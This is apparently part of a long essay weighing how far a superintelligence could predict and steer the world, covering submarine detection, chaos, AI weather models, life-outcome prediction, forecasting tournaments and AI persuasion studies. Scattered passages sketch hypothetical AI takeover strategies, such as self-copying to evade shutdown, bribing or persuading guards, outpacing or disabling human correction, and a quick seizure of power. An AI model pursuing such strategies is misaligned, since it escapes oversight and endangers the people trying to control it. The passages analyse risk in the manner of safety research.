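Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in March 2026, are more doubtful that AI could find submarines. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side could play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, jam signals or interfere with the sensors. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He also concedes that the United States tracked Soviet submarines well at times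 from the 1960s to the 1980s, so submarines could temporarily become easier to track again.

Horowitz emphasises the delay between seeing a missile truck and striking it, during which the truck may move. He calls AI's effect on hidden nuclear forces unclear, and thinks there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the wider argument about AI and nuclear stability. Pimpale's case depends on cost savings that nobody has achieved, and the doubters assume that the defender has time to respond. If a superintelligence invented and built a new kind of sensor within months, the defender might not have that time, but the superintelligence would still need factories, launch sites and ships.

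### Having to find everything

An attacker that wants to disarm a nuclear power has to find almost all of its weapons at once. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it will find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time, still leaving roughly a one in ten chance of devastating retaliation. The chances may not be independent, though, because a new sensor that worked on one submarine might work on all of them, and a good decoy might defeat every search.

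Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to convince a president, but it would have the same reason to doubt its data, since its opponents might have staged some of what it saw.

An AI that came to power by persuading officials, or by making itself indispensable, also might not need to find every weapon, including the submarines. If it had copied itself onto computers around the world, the people trying to stop it would then have the harder search, because they would have to find every copy to keep it from surviving.

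## How far ahead anyone can predict

A party that finds every hidden submarine, or every copy of an AI, knows where they are now. But a plan also depends on where they will be when it takes effect, and on what people will have done by then. In some systems, small measurement errors grow so fast that even a flawless reasoner could predict only a short way ahead.

### The horizon formula

For a chaotic system, three numbers give the prediction horizon. Call the error in measuring the present *e*, the largest error that would leave a forecast useful *E*, and the rate at which errors grow *r*. After a time *t* the error has grown to *e* multiplied by exp(*rt*). The forecast fails when that product reaches *E*, and solving for the time gives the horizon:

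*T* = ln(*E* / *e*) / *r*

Better measurement reduces the starting error *e*, but the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of *e*, so each tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time. The error's growth rate matters more, since halving it doubles the horizon. A better theory of the system prevents mistakes the forecaster would add along the way, but it can't remove the starting error.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts applied this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand 5 centimetres apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. If the ball is launched a second time from very slightly to one side, it strikes the curved disk at a slightly different angle. After the bounce, the angle between the two paths is at least twice the original gap divided by the radius. Over the 5 centimetres to the next disk, that angle widens the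 gap by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2, so the error grows about fivefold with every bounce.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces. Two paths that start an atom's width apart are 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces, so one could hit the centre of a disk that the other misses completely. Quantum mechanics prevents much further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, which would ruin the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

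A player who could measure to the width of an atom would predict nearly four times as many bounces as one who measured to a tenth of a millimetre. That large lead would come from the instruments. The geometry is simple enough for a pocket calculator, so people with the same instruments would predict as many bounces as a superintelligence.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable when its exact course does not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next spring, but past records give a good estimate of how many days will be wet. In harder cases the statistics themselves change unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, but chaos would still prevent it from knowing the details.

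### What weather forecasters have found

Meteorologists have studied for decades how far ahead the weather, a chaotic system, can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the traditional limit of two weeks to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, who used an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. In 2019 Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, tested the limit with two modern global models and also found it to be about two weeks. According to Penn State, where Zhang worked, daily forecasts for the middle latitudes were then reliable for nine or ten days, and new technology might add four or five more. After two other meteorologists questioned the methods, Zhang's group said in their *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude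 Weather?’”* (2020) that the best case was five extra days, which assumed a nearly perfect model and a starting error one tenth the size of the error at the time.

The horizon formula gives almost the same answer. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that errors in several AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, cutting the starting error to a tenth extends the forecast horizon by 3.3 doubling times, or between 4.6 and 5.1 days.

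By the same formula, each further tenfold cut would add another five days, without limit. Meteorologists expect smaller gains, because in the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest. An error in a single storm cloud can grow many times over within a day and then spread to larger weather systems. Specialists call this faster growth of smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect. If the first tenfold cut added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, no amount of measurement could add more than ten days in total.

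AI has improved forecasts within the horizon. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a program that learned from past weather records, beat the most accurate conventional system of its kind on 90 percent of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Vonich and Hakim then used GraphCast to test the horizon itself.

The researchers ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, and the final changes were about as large as ordinary errors in weather measurement. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they repeated the work with greater numerical precision. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days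 and kept some skill until day 33.

The method can't forecast next month's weather, because finding the right starting state requires already knowing that weather. Vonich and Hakim nevertheless took the result as evidence that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least 30 days. The changes may instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast.

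Their next experiment made it more likely that the adjusted starting states had been compensating for errors in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This reduced the error by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting states. Since either adjustment can improve a forecast after the fact, the improvement doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Those changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent, down from 79 percent. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on weather prediction.

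Another reason for doubt is that some AI weather models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found this in four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, though it used only one starting date. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap across several AI models and traced it to training data that leave out small, fast events. A model that doesn't reproduce this growth can't show that the real atmosphere would let anyone forecast for a month. It is still unclear how much the omission matters. Vonich and Hakim's 2025 paper suggests that small disturbances may have little influence on large weather patterns, in which case it would matter less.

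The omission may help explain why AI forecasts are so good. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models learn the average effect of small events on large ones, without tracking each small event and inheriting its fast-growing errors. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, although its errors grew more like those in the real atmosphere. It fed its output back into itself 24 times as often, so accumulated mistakes may account for some of the difference in forecast length.

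If their explanation is right, a forecaster can sometimes see further by ignoring detail. A superintelligence could look for broad quantities whose errors grow slowly (a smaller *r* in the formula), without having to simulate every gust of wind or every conversation in a ministry. This would probably let it make useful weather forecasts several days further ahead than is possible now. It is uncertain whether anyone could forecast daily weather a month ahead, and none of this research suggests that anyone could do it a year ahead.

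### Predicting people's lives

Nobody has measured a comparable growth rate for errors about society, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many months ahead a government or a war is predictable. Researchers have instead collected data about people, made predictions and counted how many were wrong.

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 was an early large test of prediction. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that 160 teams took part. The data came from a study of more than 4,200 American families with children born around 2000, whom researchers interviewed six times over 15 years. According to *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018), by one of the winning teams, each team received about 12,000 pieces of information per family, covering the years from birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were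 the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The teams could learn from the outcomes of 2,121 families, while the organisers kept the outcomes of another 1,591 secret for the final scoring.

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and the other organisers reported in 2020 that the best models explained about a fifth of the variance in hardship and grades, and roughly a twentieth in the other four outcomes. Explaining a fifth of the variance reduces the typical error by only about a tenth compared with guessing the average for every child. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes the best models as only slightly better than predicting the mean.

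A failure like this has several possible causes, and a superintelligence could overcome only some of them. If the methods were weak, a better reasoner could do well with the same data. If the data left out something important, better reasoning wouldn't help much, but better observation would. If the outcomes depended on events that nobody could have foreseen when the children were nine, neither would help. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, considers problems in the data, such as the many missing answers, and the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years.

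The teams used everything from conventional statistics to machine learning, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* reports that they made strikingly similar errors. Because every team had the same questionnaires, the similar errors are not enough to support the review's inference that some people are intrinsically hard to predict. If the questionnaires left out a devoted tutor or a long illness, every team would have misjudged the same child. The teams also had only 2,121 families whose outcomes they could learn from. The winning team's data had more than 20,000 features, nearly ten per family, so the team had little chance of reliably finding complicated patterns. An AI that already knew a great deal about schools, landlords and illness would depend less on those families.

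*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) used interviews to look for what the data had missed. The 45 families were chosen to include children whose grades had been furthest above or below the best prediction. Interviews can uncover causes that no questionnaire asked about, but a cause that seems obvious afterwards might not have helped much with prediction beforehand.

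Whether an outcome looks random depends on what the observer knows. A mother's chance of losing her job when her child was 14 depended partly on her employer's finances. No questionnaire about her family would have covered those, but the firm's accountant may have known about them months in advance. An AI with access to payrolls and company accounts could therefore predict some outcomes that looked random to all 160 teams. But if the firm's troubles began after the child was nine, the AI still couldn't have predicted those outcomes from what anybody knew when the child was nine.

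*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) used data on the same families to predict hundreds of life outcomes. The models again did poorly, which suggests that the earlier result wasn't peculiar to the six outcomes chosen. Because the data came from the same survey, the study can't show whether the errors were due to missing information or chance. PreFer, a Dutch challenge to predict who will have children, combines a survey with government registers. If such data greatly improved predictions, that would suggest that much of what looked like chance was missing information.

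Groups are often easier to predict than individuals. If each of 10,000 households independently has a 5 percent chance of eviction, the total evicted will be between 457 and 543 about 95 percent of the time, even if nobody can tell which families will lose their homes. Political events can also combine predictable pressures with unpredictable details. Many Europeans had long expected a general war before 1914, but nobody could have forecast years earlier that a driver would take a wrong turn in Sarajevo that June and stop Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car near his assassin. Historians still disagree about whether the war would have come without the assassination, so it isn't always clear afterwards which details mattered.

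### Steering instead of forecasting

Critics of the pinball argument point out that skilled players score very well without predicting 12 bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that returns it safely, and repeat. Heninger acknowledges this. His calculation shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball among the disks, but that doesn't limit how well someone can score.

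The critics also object that the argument from chaos would rule out successful human planning. If good plans required long-range prediction and the world were mostly chaotic, people couldn't have developed vaccines or landed on the moon. A defender could reply that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world, leaving little for a superintelligence to discover, but nobody has shown this, and recent progress in weather forecasting makes it hard to believe. The argument from chaos is much more plausible as a claim about particular tasks, which is how Heninger and Johnson mostly use it.

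Frequent correction can replace a long forecast. To keep the pinball among the disks for 100 bounces with a single launch, a player would need to place it to within about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷² metres, which is impossible. But if the player can nudge the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path after every bounce, the error grows only to half a millimetre before the player corrects it again. The ball can then stay among the disks indefinitely, although the player never predicts more than one bounce ahead.

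Moon missions worked similarly, since the crews fired their engines during the journey to correct their course. Some systems can be controlled with even less foresight. A rigid pendulum will stand upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, and the motor needs no information about which way the pendulum is leaning.

To control a system, the prediction horizon only has to be longer than the time between corrections. The controller must also be able to observe the system and change it in ways it can predict. Releasing a butterfly could in principle prevent a hurricane, but nobody could use one to control the weather without knowing when to release it.

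A capable planner might also change the situation so that it doesn't need the prediction. A pinball player who can't predict the ball's path could move the ball with a magnet or open the back of the machine. Lohn, who counts the unpredictability of chaotic systems among the hard limits on AI, thinks a very intelligent AI would be more likely to get around the assumptions behind such a limit than to break it. Governments can't forecast next year's hurricanes, but they can already reduce the damage by stopping people from building houses on exposed coasts.

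### Plans that chaos rules out, and plans it allows

Because of chaos, no intelligence could reliably carry out a plan that depends on a long chain of exact effects. Suppose an AI delays a train so that two officials meet on the platform, expecting their conversation to change a speech and the speech to decide a close election two years later. Thousands of other decisions would affect the result in the meantime, and tiny differences in any of them could change what followed.

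An AI that wanted a particular candidate to win could fund the campaign, watch the polls and change the advertisements whenever they stopped working. It would need to forecast only a week or two ahead, and human campaign managers already work this way. An AI could also collect money, computing power and access to important systems, which would be useful in almost any future. It wouldn't have to predict which crisis was coming if it had prepared for several.

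Other plans need someone to act in a certain way, but it doesn't matter who. If an AI had to bribe one of 500 guards, and each had a 1 percent chance of accepting, it would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding a willing guard without knowing in advance which one. But if each guard was as likely to report the offer as to accept it, a report would come first about half the time.

Barak and Edelman's expectation that an AI's lead shrinks as plans get longer applies better to forecasting than to steering. If errors double every day, an error grows to 128 times its size between a committee's weekly meetings, but by only about 3 percent between a program's hourly corrections. Over several years, the program's repeated small advantages could matter far more than any difference in long-range foresight.

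People can also steer events by correcting problems as they arise, and they don't always need to be as clever as their opponent to do it. A thermostat offsets the effect of an open window by responding only to the room's temperature. Similarly, a bank that checks its accounts every night can reverse a suspicious transfer before it leads to further trouble. To push such a system off course, an AI would have to act faster than the correction, overwhelm it or switch it off.

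Steering also requires continuing contact. An AI hiding from people would risk being discovered each time it checked on its plan or made a correction, so it might have to rely on forecasts it had made long before. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a secret plot that takes years, but a much smaller one to a seizure of power that takes days. It is smaller still for an AI that people have already put in charge of a budget or a power grid, because it can make corrections openly and as often as it likes.

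## How AI and human forecasters compare so far

An AI that steered events by making frequent corrections would mostly need forecasts of the next few weeks or months. Questions in forecasting tournaments cover roughly the same range, and since 2024 several tournaments have compared AI systems with skilled human forecasters. The humans were well ahead in mid-2025, but by the end of 2026 the two were too close to tell apart on these questions.

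### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna gives a 90 percent chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the month, and Ben gives 60 percent. If it lasts, Anna scores 0.01 (0.1 squared) and Ben scores 0.16. If it breaks down, Anna scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36. A person who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Good Judgment Project adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so its scores are twice as large.

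Brier scores depend heavily on the questions, so someone who answers only easy ones can get an excellent score without much skill. A head-to-head score avoids this problem by comparing two forecasters on the same event. Metaculus, a forecasting website, divides the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. Anna gave the ceasefire a 90 percent chance of lasting, and Ben gave it 60 percent. If it lasts, Anna scores about +41 against Ben. If it breaks down, she scores about −139, because she gave that outcome only 10 percent and he gave it 40. A score of zero means the two did equally well, though both may have done badly.

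### Professionals against bots

In spring 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on its site, with a team of ten AI programs, or bots, on the same 99 questions. Typical questions in the tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so no bot could join the team through luck on the 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

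The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), which is roughly the score it would get by giving a 59 percent chance to outcomes that the professionals gave 60 percent. In the second quarter of 2025 it had scored −20.03, which is like giving 49 percent where the professionals gave 60.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported an even closer result for the next tournament.

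| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer score is less precise than the spring one. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. So although the score looks like a tie, the bots could have been somewhat better or worse than the professionals.

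The individual rankings favoured people more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and only two bots beat the tenth. In summer, four professionals beat every bot. Metaculus trusts the team comparison more, because luck can easily move one person or bot up or down a long ranking. The professionals could also read one another's forecasts before submitting their own, so the other nine probably helped each person's score somewhat. The bots got no such help until Metaculus combined their answers. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 or slightly better.

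The professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did better on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although there were too few of each kind to be sure of the difference.

### The claim of parity

The best-known claim that AI has caught up is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasts. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events.

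AI has an advantage on dataset questions because it can look up a long series of figures and calculate how often they have risen or fallen. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of humanlike judgement. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

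Across both kinds of question, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time if the two were equally accurate. For DeepMind it was 0.14. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute says only that parity is likely. It also warns that the results may change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives an example in which four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of dataset questions in March, but three of them had fallen below by April.

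The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered new questions every two weeks since then. No superforecaster has answered the questions used to score the newer systems, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from each forecaster's squared error. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions where the market's was 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's is slightly better, at −0.022.

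This adjustment works only if beating the market was as hard in 2024 as it is now, and it may have become harder. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI is now flooding prediction markets, and competition between capable bots should make prices more accurate. If the market has become harder to beat, the adjustment underrates the newer systems.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the comparison is unfair to people for other reasons. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method. The company also doubts that market questions require much judgement. One of the institute's examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can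 largely answer from climate data.

Some features of ForecastBench favour people, however. A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute post objected that it is unfair to compare a single AI model with the median forecast of many superforecasters, because a median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts it is drawn from. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

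A new round with superforecasters would remove much of the uncertainty. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. On Metaculus, professionals and bots already answer the same questions at about the same time, so its near-ties are currently better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's.

### Beating the market price

A forecaster can do well on market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants the price from ten days before forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw it too. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the prices it had seen.

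*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the benchmark's own scoring method to test how much each entrant added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few out of 527 would appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Others had already singled out those two, so there is a case for testing them separately, and both beat the market when tested that way.

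Dominus describes this as a failure to beat the price the entrants had seen, but the test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate because it reflected another ten days of news. In a simpler comparison, 69 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored higher than an entrant who had just copied the older price. Dominus didn't check how many of those leads were due to luck.

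Basic models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench converts its Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50 percent gets 50. On market questions, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it. These models lacked the research tools that Cassi's system uses, but the result shows how much of an AI's apparent foresight can come from other people's forecasts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about leading models over 25 rounds and finds no improvement with scale. It reports that superforecasters added far more, though it had only one round of human forecasts.

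The Financial Times compared how well AI, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90 for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but it normally makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the test covers few cases.

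Some AI forecasters do seem to make money from the market's mistakes. A developer at the startup Preseen used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. This is compatible with what Dominus found, because ForecastBench makes its entrants answer every question, whereas a gambler can bet only on the few prices that look wrong. People who lose money with their bots also get less attention. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, adds that AI can search hundreds of markets a week for wrong prices, while a person may need hours to find and study one. The developer told Alexander he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

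### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also holds a contest each season, the Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots can enter. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus users then estimated a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September. Bots also finished second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

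The victory is weaker evidence than the contests between teams. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who comes first, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. Only two of the ten leading people in the spring Cup were also among the leaders partway through the summer Cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

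### A shared ceiling or two lines crossing

The near-ties between AI and human forecasters in 2026 could mean that both are close to the same limit, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or that AI is still improving and is just now passing the human level.

One more tournament can't show whether AI forecasting has stopped improving. The bot team's score against the professionals rose from −20 to −1 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, which looks like rapid improvement, and has changed little since, which looks like a ceiling. Alexander estimates that AI forecasting has recently improved by about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. At that rate, the bot team would gain only about four points between tournaments, which is less than the margin of error in summer, but about 11 points over a year. If the bot team beat the professionals by 11 points in 2027, that would be strong evidence against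 a ceiling at the human level. A ceiling would become more likely if the bots stayed within a few points of zero for several more tournaments while AI kept improving at other tasks.

A long series of ties could also occur because both teams were benefiting from better AI. Top forecasters already use AI for research, so their accuracy could improve as fast as the bots'. The head-to-head score would then stay near zero even if both teams were becoming much more accurate. The organisers could check for this by including a team of people with only simple tools, the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their prediction.

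If two forecasters have equal scores over many questions but often disagree, their average will beat both of them, so neither can be at the limit of possible accuracy. For example, if one says 70 percent and the other 50 percent, the Brier score of their average, 60 percent, will be 0.01 better than the mean of their two scores, whatever happens. In the spring tournament the two teams' forecasts were fairly similar. Judging by the spread of their head-to-head scores, averaging their forecasts would have gained less than half a point over the mean of the two teams' scores. This is consistent with both teams being near the limit, but it would also happen if both had read the same news and made the same mistakes.

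The bots' known faults suggest that they still have some room to improve. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. Better information could also help. The British startup Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls. If that makes its forecasts more accurate, part of the apparent limit on accuracy came from other forecasters' lack of such data.

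Even if AI and human forecasters always stayed equally accurate, AI could make many more forecasts. The Hindustan Times says a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry relying on people could afford forecasts about a few dangers, but an AI could forecast thousands and update its forecasts every day. The ministry could buy AI forecasts too, so this advantage matters most against opponents who don't use AI.

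### What the tournaments leave out

Tournament questions have a clear set of possible answers, and much of the relevant information is public. People resisting an AI would first have to realise that there was something to ask about, such as whether a contractor had copied the key to a particular server room. That question wouldn't appear in a tournament or have a market price, and the models in the ForecastBench test did little better than always saying 50 percent when they had no price to start from. But an AI might have inside information, like the contractor's emails. Success in public tournaments doesn't show how well either side would use information that the other lacked.

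A forecast also rarely changes the outcome of a tournament question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. But in a struggle for power, an opponent with access to the same forecasting program could choose whichever move the program gave the lowest probability. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and oil prices but easy to fool in a conflict.

Planning requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if someone took a particular action. Most tournament questions are unconditional. In late 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI had improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters. They are now using Freeciv,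 a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. Real elections can't be replayed this way, though a game is far simpler than politics.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. The post lists this forecast among their failures. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when technology changes quickly. People trying to judge when an AI might become dangerous would face the same difficulty.

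Forecasting years ahead is harder still to test, because researchers have to wait for the answers. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) announces a somewhat longer contest, open to AI, with questions that resolve by the end of 2027. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people's judgement still gives them an edge when forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

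## How well AI systems and people can read each other

People and AI systems competing for power would need to predict each other's behaviour, which forecasting tournaments don't test. An AI might need to know whether a particular guard would do it a favour, and people might need to know whether an AI that has behaved well for a year is about to stop. Nobody has measured this ability in a real struggle between people and AI, but researchers have tested how well AI can persuade people and predict their answers, and how well people can work out what is going on inside an AI.

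### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI (typically for 14 minutes), and rated it again. Participants didn't know which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the changes in participants' ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

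| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

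These results are weaker evidence that the AI reads people well than they first appear. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims accounted for most of the differences in persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI probably won by saying more, and the experiments give little reason to think it understood its partners better than the debaters did. An AI seeking power would not be held to human speed, though, so it would keep this advantage.

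The participants read their partners badly. Those whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied to them (correlation 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. But when the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

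An AI that wanted a guard to open a door would need his agreement for only a minute, so it wouldn't matter if the persuasion later wore off. That would matter to an AI that depended on human allies for years, unless it kept talking to them. The guard would also be risking his job, whereas participants in the experiments were only asked to change an opinion or give away part of a £1 bonus. The experiments therefore barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own interests. They also involved strangers who had agreed to a text conversation, and people who knew that an AI was hostile might refuse to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that trusted friends or experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than the people they tested.

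### Predicting what people will do

An AI might persuade people more effectively if it could predict how they would respond. Language models already predict the responses of groups fairly well. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that OpenAI's GPT-4 could anticipate the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. These included unpublished experiments whose results GPT-4 hadn't seen, so it wasn't simply remembering them. The review also reports that language models predict some economic field experiments poorly, particularly those on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

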